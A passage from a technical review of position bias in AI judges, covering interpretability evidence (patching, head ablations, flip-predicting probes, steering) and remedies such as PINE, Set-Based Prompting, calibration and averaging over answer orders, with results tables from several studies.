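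Patching a single option can be more specific. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes two ways to do this in multiple-choice questions. The first copies an option's activation into the option with the same text in the other prompt, and the second copies it into the option with the same letter. Comparing the results tests whether the signal belongs to the text or to the letter.

In an ablation, the researcher sets the output of some heads to zero and runs the judge on both orders again. The table shows what would happen to the Japan pair if those heads supplied part of b and had no other effect.

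| Heads switched off | Remaining b | First slot's lead in AB | First slot's lead in BA | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | first slot both times |
| Heads that supply 44% of b | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.06 | first slot both times |
| Heads that supply 54% of b | 0.46 | 0.96 | −0.04 | answer A both times |

This pair still flips after the bias b is nearly halved, because b is still larger than the quality gap d. An ablation therefore stops flips only in pairs whose quality gap is between the new b and the old b.

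### When the choice takes shape

Mukherjee and Sitaram assembled 64 open-weight evaluators, 50 of them generative judges. They intervened on the 41 judges whose layers they could edit within their available memory.

Their probes show that a judge can have the relevant information and still give the wrong verdict. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better, the 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time after averaging over both orders. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Much of this accuracy came from surface features such as length, but with nine of these features removed, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

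The same data give some idea of how much position bias affects accuracy. Across eight benchmarks, averaging over both orders raised the judges' mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5%, and on the easier RewardBench set from 69.0% to 81.5%. On LLMBar it lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%. Position bias moves accuracy towards 50% regardless of the judge's other biases, so on LLMBar it had partly masked a preference for longer answers.

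To find where in the network a judge's verdict forms, Mukherjee and Sitaram replaced the vector at the position just before the verdict with the one from the run with the answers swapped. They tried this patch at ten depths on 8 to 12 pairs per judge and recorded the shallowest depth at which it changed the verdict on most pairs. For two judges, the patch did not do this at any depth. For the other 39, the median was 0.58 of the way through the network, or about layer 19 in a 32-layer model.

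They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an intermediate vector to get token scores early. The lens output first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91, about layer 29 of 32. In 34 of the 39 judges, this was later than the depth at which the patch took effect. A middle layer can apparently hold the deciding information in a form that later layers can use but the last step can't yet decode. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, at a depth of 0.9 to 1.0.

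The 0.58 figure is rough because it comes from ten depths and about ten pairs per judge. Because of the blind spot in patching, it also reflects when the judge settles on a text more than where order starts to affect the verdict. The appendix gives a "position-bias flip rate" of 0.95 to 1.0 without naming the judges or pairs. A judge that picked the same slot that often would rarely change its answer under a late patch, so either the patched pairs were different or "flip" means something else there.

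### The heads that carry position bias

The ablations test position bias more directly. Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the top-ranked attention heads, which cut what they call the bias gap by 33% to 54%. Switching off random heads cut it by about 3%.

The paper doesn't give the formula for the gap, the number of heads, or the rule used to rank them. Its methods include switching off one head at a time, so the ranking is probably based on how much the bias changed without each head. The gap presumably measures how much better an answer does in one slot than in the other.

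Results on new data are better evidence than results on the data used to pick the heads. Picking the heads with the largest effects guarantees some reduction on the same data, since a few will look effective by chance. Heads chosen on one benchmark cut the gap by 51% on others, compared with 44% on the original data, as reported in the appendix. Their effect therefore isn't specific to one set of questions.

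A smaller gap could still mean a weaker judge rather than a fairer one. Suppose the ablation shrank both d and b by 44%, from 0.5 and 1 to 0.28 and 0.56. The gap would also fall by 44%, but every verdict would stay the same, and the first slot would still win the Japan pair in both orders. The flip rate after ablation, together with agreement with human labels, would show which had happened. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that removing length bias left agreement unchanged, but they report neither figure for the position heads.

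Between 46% and 67% of the gap remains after the ablation. Some of it may come from many heads with small effects, or from heads whose effects grow when others are ablated. Feed-forward networks may also contribute. In a separate analysis in the same paper, they carried more of the biased effect than attention did.

The ablation also doesn't show what signal the heads carry. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't report whether the heads push the verdict towards the first answer or the second, or what they attend to. They also don't describe a test that varies the labels independently of the order. If the first answer was always labelled "A", some of these heads might bias the verdict towards the letter rather than the position.

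Part of the bias that the heads carry might also appear only with the method they used to read verdicts. They compared the scores of the verdict tokens at a fixed position, which Villuri and colleagues found tends to favour the first slot when a judge isn't about to give its verdict. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's fine-tuning experiment, one judge, Mistral-Small-24B, gave a verdict in the expected format only 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning.

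Researchers have also reduced position effects by removing a direction from the activations instead of removing a head. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models' scores changed with the position of the correct option, with deviations of 2% to 28% across the four positions. Removing a direction identified by a probe significantly reduced this variation in three of the models. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a similar method on length bias, which fell from 0.41 to −0.11.

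All these results show that the position heads can influence the verdict. To show that the judge normally uses them, researchers would have to measure, without intervening on the judge, what these heads add to the residual stream on new pairs, and check whether that amount predicts which pairs flip and towards which slot. Removing order sensitivity altogether would not answer the question. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) changes attention so that the options can't attend to one another, but this blocks every route between them at once, so it doesn't reveal which one carried the bias.

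### Why attribution pointed to other components

Ablating every head in a large model takes many runs, so researchers often estimate importance with direct logit attribution, which needs only one. This method calculates how much a component's addition to the residual stream would raise one verdict token's logit relative to the other's if nothing else changed.

Attribution misses the effect a component has through later components that use its output. Suppose head X adds 0.18 to the first slot's lead directly and another 0.82 by changing what later layers do, while head Y adds 0.5 directly and affects nothing else. Attribution ranks Y above X, although switching off X would remove twice as much of the lead as switching off Y.

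Mukherjee and Sitaram found that, across the 41 judges, attribution scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of switching components off. Attribution peaked at layer 30 and the causal effect at layer 18. They estimate that 82% of the biased effect was indirect, which explains the mismatch. For reward models, the correlation was 0.32. A check with random heads showed that an earlier estimate of about 0.97 for those models was an artefact.

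*Anchored Answers* (2024), an earlier attempt to locate position bias, traced GPT-2's bias towards option A to particular attention heads and to vectors stored in the feed-forward networks, largely by measuring how these changed the scores of the answer letters. Because the study used multiple-choice letters, it can't separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its label.

In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked three Qwen2.5 models which of two companies was the better investment, using all 306 ordered pairs of 18 large American firms. With the default instructions, listing a company first instead of second typically raised its probability of being chosen by 62 to 83 percentage points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 23 to 83 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the criterion. In the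 14-billion-parameter model, the effect was close to zero on most criteria but 28 points when the question was about risk.

Dimino and colleagues locate the bias in the middle and late layers and in a few recurring heads. They switched off each head in turn and measured the change in the first company's lead over the second. When they reworded the question, about 40% to 46% of the most influential tenth of heads stayed the same. If they had picked a tenth of the heads at random each time, about 10% would have recurred.

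But a head can recur for reasons unrelated to position. For example, a head that helps the model recognise Nvidia as a strong company will change the lead whenever Nvidia is in the pair. Averaging the signed changes over both orders would cancel this effect, but Dimino and colleagues don't say whether they did this. They also didn't test random heads as a control, or switch off the recurring heads together to see whether the bias fell.

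Dimino and colleagues' evidence on layers is weaker still. They applied the model's last step to the residual stream at each layer, which shows where a preference becomes readable, but Mukherjee and Sitaram found that preferences become readable long after the point where an intervention can change them. The direction of the preference is also uncertain. Dimino and colleagues interpret their layer results as a slight preference for the second company in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in their behavioural results the same model strongly favours the first.

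### Predicting a flip from one order

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, in *Will the Judge Flip?* (October 2026), tested whether a judge's activations in the order AB show whether its verdict would change in the order BA. They used three Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off, and Llama-3.1-8B on 534 JudgeBench pairs. Each judge wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score before its verdict. The probe read the residual stream just before the verdict token, at one of four depths. The only information it had from the BA run was the flip labels it was trained on.

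They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that flips than to a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The baseline combined the judge's stated confidence, the gap between the scores of the two verdict tokens, the difference in answer length, and the judge's choice in AB.

| Judge | Probe | Baseline | Probe, same AB choice | Baseline, same AB choice | Probe on MT-Bench |
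|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.635 | 0.527 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.744 | 0.620 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.785 | 0.660 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.614 | 0.490 | 0.734 |

The columns headed "same AB choice" compare only pairs on which the judge picked the same slot in AB, because the choice itself can help predict a flip. If b is positive and constant, a second answer that wins in AB has won despite the bias toward the first slot, so it must also win when it moves into that slot. All the flips then come from pairs on which the first answer won in AB. A probe could therefore predict flips well from the choice alone, and this seems to explain part of the probe's success on Qwen3-8B. But in every judge, the probe's advantage over the baseline was larger among pairs with the same choice.

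For the last column, the researchers trained the probes on JudgeBench and applied them unchanged to 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench. The probes still worked, so they had learned more than what JudgeBench questions look like.

It is less clear what the probes detect. A pair flips when d is smaller than b in absolute value, so a probe could succeed by recognising near-ties, without detecting anything about position. The gap between the verdict scores doesn't reliably identify near-ties if b varies from pair to pair. A lead of 1.5 could come from d = 0.5 and b = 1, which flips, or from d = 1.3 and b = 0.2, which doesn't. The activations may represent d and b separately, or they may reflect how hard the question is. The researchers acknowledge that their baseline doesn't cover every measure of difficulty.

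They also warn that their results are predictive and don't show that the judge uses the information. Mukherjee and Sitaram call this decodability. The natural next step would be to intervene along the probe's direction. If that changed how strongly the judge favoured a slot but didn't change its sensitivity to quality, the direction would represent something close to b.

The probe could be useful even if it only finds near-ties. On the pairs that flipped, the AB verdict matched JudgeBench's reference answer 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% on the other pairs. Someone running a judge could use the probe to pick out the pairs likely to flip and rejudge only those in the swapped order. Shaik and colleagues didn't test such a policy or measure how much computation it would save.

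### One evaluator, several output formats

Position bias could enter while the judge weighs the answers, or later, when it turns its preference into a label. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of output format in five open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and found evidence for two such stages. Gemma-3-12B, for instance, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

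The researchers built pairs of prompts that should receive opposite ratings and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. They multiplied the change in one component's output by the sensitivity of the final rating to that change. This sensitivity accounts for all later layers, so the method includes indirect effects that direct logit attribution misses. When they tested the estimates by patching, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly the whole difference in rating in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task.

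Researchers traced each task in two formats, a rating and a yes-or-no label, and found that both used a shared part of the model in the middle and late layers, which they call the Latent Evaluator. Other components served only one format. In Gemma-3-12B on a grammar task, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed were shared, 9 served only the rating and 5 served only the label.

In four of the models, switching off the shared part destroyed the ratings but generally did less damage to factual knowledge than switching off a random set of the same size. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose score on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, compared with about 56% after random ablations, so its shared part is evidently used for more than judging.

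To test whether the shared part carries the judgement, the researchers copied its activations from a prompt that was rated five stars into a yes-or-no prompt that should get a negative answer. The table shows how often the answer became positive. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
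| Grammar | 100%* | 91.7%* | 25.0%* | 14.9% | 0% |
| Inference | 99.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Sentence similarity | 100% | 5.1% | no result | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 41.2% | 22.2%* | 7.7%* | 5.3%* |

The transfer works well in Qwen2.5-7B, but the answer changed less than half the time in 16 of the 24 cells with a result. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the later, format-specific components, which may not work with an unfamiliar pattern of activations. They acknowledge that the shared part's own activations may instead depend on the format, but they favour the first explanation because changing a single direction in the shared part still affected the output. The evidence that a model uses one evaluator for every format is therefore strong in Qwen2.5-7B and suggestive in the other models.

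None of these prompts asked a model to choose between two candidate answers, so the study doesn't test order, but its distinction between shared and format-specific components suggests a way to investigate position bias. If the bias arises in the shared part, it should stay much the same when the judge answers with a letter, a number or the words "first" and "second". If it arises in the format-specific components, it should change with the format, as a label bias would. Running a swap test in several formats would begin to check this. Switching off Mukherjee and Sitaram's position heads under each format would then show whether the same heads matter every time.

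### Steering towards and away from a bias

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence of influence in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, though not for order. They studied seven cues that should not affect a score, including a claim that GPT-2 wrote the answer and a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. The judges scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10. Notes about unhappy reviewers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points on average.

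In three open-weight judges, the researchers compared activations with and without each cue to find a direction v associated with the bias. For three cues that lower scores, they then changed the residual stream at one layer:

new h = old h + αv

With a positive α, a judge scored clean answers as low as if they had contained the cue. When α was negative, answers containing the cue got scores close to their original ones. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different bias had 2 to 2.5 times less effect than the matching direction but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one, so the biases seem to share part of their representation.

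Producing a bias and then reversing it is better evidence than weakening it, because damage to the network is unlikely to both produce and reverse a bias. Xu and colleagues still claim only "interventional sufficiency", meaning that the direction is enough to move the score. The judge may normally reach the same result through a different mechanism. They tested four other judges, including GPT-4.1, only through the scores those judges gave.

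The method can't be applied directly to order. An answer can appear with or without a note about unhappy reviewers, but two answers in one prompt always have an order, so there is no neutral version to compare with. Subtracting the activations for BA from those for AB doesn't isolate the effect of order, because a constant bias towards the first slot is in both runs and cancels out, leaving only the judge's response to the two texts.

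A more suitable comparison would use pairs of equal quality and average the activations for each pair over both orders. Researchers could take the difference in activations between pairs on which the first slot won both times and pairs on which the second slot did. They could then add this candidate direction to a judge's activations on new pairs, or subtract it. If adding it made the judge favour the first slot and subtracting it made the judge favour the second, without changing verdicts on pairs with a clear winner, they would have the same kind of evidence for position bias that Xu and colleagues have for three of their seven biases.

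## What happens to the effect when a suspected cause is removed?

Switching off the position heads in open-weight judges left about half to two-thirds of the position bias in place, so order must also affect the verdict in other ways. Some remedies block all of these at once, while others correct a single step in the process. Researchers designed them to make models more reliable, but each one also tests a possible mechanism by removing a suspected cause and showing how much of the effect remains.

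### Closing every route

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* traces order effects to the causal mask and the positional encoding. Its remedy, PINE (short for position-invariant inference), changes both and needs no training. When a judge compares answers A and B, every attention head in every layer works as follows:

1. Each answer's tokens can draw on the whole of the other answer. Within its own answer, a token still draws only on itself and earlier tokens.
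2. Before applying the positional encoding, the head measures how strongly the tokens of one answer attend to those of the other. It divides the total by the other answer's length to get an importance score. Without that division, pilot tests turned the position bias into a length bias.
3. The head then assigns new positions. While it processes A, it treats A as the last text and B as coming before it. While it processes B, it does the reverse. With more than two candidates, it places the more important ones closer.
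4. The head applies the positional encoding to these new positions and computes attention as usual. Tokens after the answers, including the one that produces the verdict, treat the more important answer as the nearer one.

With PINE, the output can't depend on the input order. When a token enters the network, its vector depends only on the token itself. PINE's importance scores use no positional information, so they are the same for the orders AB and BA, as are the positions PINE assigns from them and the attention weights. So if the vectors entering a layer don't depend on the order, those leaving it don't either, and this holds for every layer up to the last. The argument fails if PINE skips even one layer or head.

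This proof doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it would also hold for random weights. It confirms that order can affect the output only through the mask and the encoding, but not why a particular judge favours one slot. The paper's tests on the reasoning part of RewardBench show how much that preference varies. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the midpoint is the average accuracy across the two fixed orders.

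| Judge | Right answer first | Right answer second | Midpoint | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
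| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

The two smallest Qwen models did much better when the right answer came second, and the larger ones did better when it came first. All of them have a causal mask and rotary encoding, so those two components alone don't determine which position a model favours.

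PINE's benefit is probably smaller than the paper reports. The paper compares PINE with a random order, and the average gain across the nine models is 7.1 points. But a random order should score close to the midpoint of the two fixed orders, and for four of the models it scored below both, which is hard to explain by chance. Measured from the midpoint, the average gain is 3.6 points. On the whole of RewardBench, the gain is 0.8 points instead of 1.7.

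The midpoint is also the better baseline for studying the mechanism. A pair whose verdict flips is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it adds half a point to the midpoint. In the simple model of the verdict, removing the position term b leaves only the quality difference d to determine the decision. PINE should therefore beat the midpoint if d usually has the correct sign on those pairs. The small gain on the full benchmark could mean that d is often little better than a guess on them. It could also mean that the unfamiliar attention pattern reduces accuracy on other pairs by about as much as PINE improves it on these.

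On judging tasks, PINE took about twice as long as a normal run, or roughly as long as judging both orders. With 20 documents it took about eight times as long, although the code had not been optimised. Combining a judge's results from both orders scored 65.9% with Llama-3 8B and 61.3% with Qwen1.5 7B on the full benchmark, compared with 66.7% and 61.5% for PINE. On the reasoning part, PINE led by between four and five points.

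### Keeping the candidates apart

Set-Based Prompting, introduced in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024), provides the same guarantee in the opposite way, by preventing the candidates from attending to one another. Each candidate also starts at the same position number, so reordering them changes neither the attention mask nor the positional encoding. Tokens after the candidates can still attend to all of them.

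The method was tested on multiple-choice questions with the option letters removed. On MMLU, it was compared with normal prompting in all 24 orders of the options. With the method, the Llama 2 models did about as well as in a typical order, or better, but Llama 3 did about as badly as in its worst order. In a smaller test, changing only the attention mask reduced the effect of reversing the options much more than changing only the positional encoding, although the amount varied between models.

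McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons why accuracy can fall: the model does less computation, it can't use one option while processing another, and it receives input unlike its training data. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning models on this input format improved their accuracy. That supports the third reason, though practice on multiple-choice questions may explain some of the improvement.

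Neither paper tested judges, but the PINE researchers ran Parallel Context Windows, an older method with the same two changes, on RewardBench. It scored 61.7% with Llama-3 8B and 55.2% with Qwen1.5 7B, about five to six points lower than PINE. Both methods are fully independent of order, so the difference must have another cause, most likely that PINE lets the judge compare the answers while processing them.

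The PINE researchers also tested a partial version of this method, which tells us more about the direction of the bias. It blocks attention between the two answers but leaves their positions unchanged. The researchers suspected that the causal mask generally favours distant text and rotary encoding favours nearby text. If so, blocking this attention should leave mainly a bias towards the second answer. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench.

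| Judge | Normal: right answer first | Normal: right answer second | Blocked: right answer first | Blocked: right answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 43.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 60.7 | 44.1 |

The same change to the architecture moved the two judges in opposite directions. Llama-3 8B switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second, as the hypothesis predicts, but Qwen1.5 7B favoured the first answer even more strongly than before. The effect of each component must therefore depend on the trained weights.

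### Correcting attention or a single channel

Two narrower interventions correct something that the mask and the encoding influence, without changing either. Both interventions target the lost-in-the-middle problem, and neither was tested on judgements.

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, assume that a model's attention to the document in position k is roughly

attention = relevance of the document + bias of position k

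One study estimated the bias by putting the same dummy document in each position and measuring how much attention it received. Subtracting this from the attention to a real document in the same position gave an estimate of the real document's relevance. The study then rescaled the model's attention to match these estimates.

With 20 documents and the relevant one in the middle, that document was among the three that received the most attention 21% of the time before Hsieh and colleagues corrected for position-driven attention, and 68% afterwards. The correction also raised the accuracy of the two 7-billion-parameter models they tested by 6 to 15 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle. The models could evidently recognise the document, but position-driven attention had stopped them from using it. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether this attention bias comes from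 the training text, the architecture or the training process.

The same correction might do little for a model acting as a judge. GPT-4 used both answers in the Japan case. In the long-list experiments by Lin and colleagues, attention did not predict which candidate a model chose.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, tested how the causal mask affects attention in later layers. They had Mistral-7B look up one of 50 key-value pairs. In layers 2 to 8, they stopped the target pair from attending to anything before it, as if it were the first pair in the list. Attention to the target then rose in layers 15 to 20, which they had not changed, and accuracy rose with it. A target in the middle received almost as much attention as one at the start. The early layers must therefore write some information about position into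 the residual stream, which later layers use.

The researchers then looked for channels (individual numbers in each token's vector) that rise or fall steadily with position. In each model, they multiplied one such channel by 0.5 or less, but only where it affected the last token's attention in the middle layers. Average lookup accuracy rose from 82.3% to 97.5% for Gemma-7B but fell from 71.0% to 53.9% for Llama 2 13B. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 63.6% when the target was at the start and rose from 78.0% to 94.6% when it was at the end.

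In Vicuna-7B, scaling the channel by a factor above 1 shifted attention towards the start of the list, while a strongly negative factor shifted it towards the end. The ability to move the effect in both directions is good evidence that the channel influences it. The researchers ran the altered models on MMLU only to check that general accuracy hadn't suffered. Testing whether such a channel contributes to b would require scaling it in a judge and running a swap test.

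### Is order dependence learned or built in?

If a model learns its position preference from the order of its training examples, shuffling those examples should remove it. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested this on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that picks an option from a list. Laya reads the question and all the options in one pass and scores each option. It doesn't generate text and has no causal mask, but the order of the options can still affect its scores through rotary encoding.

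When the researchers reordered the options of 951 questions, the released model changed its answer on 25.8% of them, so order sensitivity does not require a causal mask. They then trained three new versions on the same 2,818 examples, one with the options in their original order, one with them shuffled, and one with them shuffled and kept apart, much as in Set-Based Prompting. In a separate test, they gave each model 12 options with identical descriptions, so that the descriptions could not explain any preference. The last column gives the probability of the most favoured slot divided by that of the least favoured.

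| Version | Answers that changed with order | Average accuracy | Slot preference, identical options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 25.8% | 69.1% | 4.9 |
| Trained, original order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 1.4 |
| Trained, shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% | 2.2 |
| Trained, shuffled, options kept apart | 0.5% | 86.0% | 1.2 |

Training on the original order, without shuffling, removed 14.4 of the 18.6 points that shuffled training removed, and it also made the model far more accurate. In the simple model, a judge that recognises the right answer more clearly has a larger d, so it flips less often even if b stays the same.

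The extra benefit of shuffling is less certain. Across training runs with different random seeds, the flip rate ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it, so the ranges overlap. The shuffled version also had a stronger slot preference among identical options than the unshuffled one. On real 12-option questions, though, only the shuffled version and the version with the options kept apart had no detectable difference in accuracy between slots.

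Training can make order matter much less, but a preference for certain positions may persist and appear when the options give little reason to choose between them. Keeping the options apart removed almost all of the order dependence with hardly any loss of accuracy, unlike in Llama 3, which had not been trained on that format. These results come from one small model classifying short texts, with questions and answers written by another AI model, so they are only indirect evidence about judges.

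### Correcting the output

Other remedies leave the network alone and adjust its answers. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that a common measure of option bias combines two separate things. The measure is the standard deviation of how often a model picks each option letter. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

bias score = flip rate × skew

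where the skew is the same standard deviation calculated only from questions whose answer changes with the order. Questions with a stable answer spread their choices evenly over the letters, so they add nothing.

The judge from the earlier example flipped on 25 of 100 pairs, 20 times towards the first slot and 5 times towards the second. The slots' shares of the flips are 80% and 20%, which gives a skew of 0.3 and a bias score of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. A judge that flips on 15 of 100 pairs, always towards the first slot, has a skew of 0.5 and the same bias score.

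One study compared two remedies on questions with at least three options. PriDe estimates the model's prior probability for each option letter and divides it out of the model's answer probabilities. The other asks each question twice, with the options in one order and then reversed, and multiplies each option's two probabilities.

| Remedy | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Pairs of models whose ranking changes with order | Change in accuracy | Change in questions always answered wrongly |
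|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Combining with the reverse order | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe reduced the skew but hardly changed the flip rate, so a letter prior seems to determine which letter unstable answers move to more than whether they are unstable. Combining the two orders removed about a third of the flips, partly by settling questions on the same wrong answer in every order. Combining the orders also can't remove a preference for the two middle options, because reversing four options swaps B with C and leaves both in the middle. Ok and colleagues describe how answers change but don't identify the cause inside the model.

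In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) developed a correction specifically for judges. They run the judge on a set of pairs with the answers and labels swapped in different ways, then fit a function that turns its probability for "A" into a corrected one. The method needs no human labels. The function is fitted so that the corrected probabilities favour the same text in every arrangement. Because a function that always returned 50% would meet this goal perfectly, they had to add a term that rewards decisive answers.

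The function can only rise as the original probability rises, so in effect it moves the cut-off for choosing "A". In the earlier PriDe example, the judge gave "A" 78% when A was text X and 61% when A was text Y. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 70% would make the judge pick X both times. But the same cut-off applies to every pair, so it corrects the judge's average preference, not a b that varies from pair to pair.

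The results fit that limit. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on RewardBench, the imbalance between the two labels, measured as a standard deviation in accuracy, fell from 16.8 to 5.5 points, but accuracy rose only from 65.3% to 67.1%. Agreement between the judge's verdicts across swaps rose from 20 to 32 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, so much of the inconsistency remained. Telling the judges to avoid position bias lowered average agreement for five of the six models tested.

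### Averaging over orders

For two answers, the most direct remedy is to judge them in both orders and average the results. Answer X leads by d + b when it comes first and by d − b when it comes second, where b is the effect of position, so its average lead is d. This works even if b differs between pairs, which a single cut-off can't correct for.

The result depends heavily on how the two runs are combined. In the last example, X gets 78% when it comes first and 39% when it comes second. Combining the verdicts gives a tie, because each text wins once, while averaging the probabilities gives X about 59%. Wang and colleagues compared these methods on RewardBench with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, counting a tie as half right. Accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the verdicts and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before choosing a winner. The two methods give the same answer when the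 runs agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which they disagreed. Evidently, the probabilities still contain useful information about quality in many pairs where the verdict flips. A judge that writes out its reasoning first may lose much of this information if its probabilities move close to 0 or 1, as GPT-4o's did.

As the number of candidates k grows, averaging over all k! orders soon takes too many runs. Rotating the list takes only k runs and puts each item in every position once, which cancels a fixed preference for any position. But rotation mostly preserves the sequence. In the four rotations of ABCD, B comes directly after A three times, and A never comes directly after B. If reading A first makes B look worse, B's average score still reflects that disadvantage.

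Even with two answers, averaging can only recover a preference that the judge has. If a judge ignores the texts and always favours one slot, the average is a tie, which is unbiased but gives no information about them. If d has the wrong sign, averaging turns a verdict that was right in one order into one that is wrong in both. Similarly, voting over several orders took about four times as much computation but raised Laya's accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%, because most of the model's errors were the same in every order.

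The order can also change how a judge assesses the texts. One model in *Tampered ML* criticised an omission in one order and praised it in the other. Averaging the two verdicts would cancel any advantage from being placed first, but the model would still have to work out whether the omission was a flaw.
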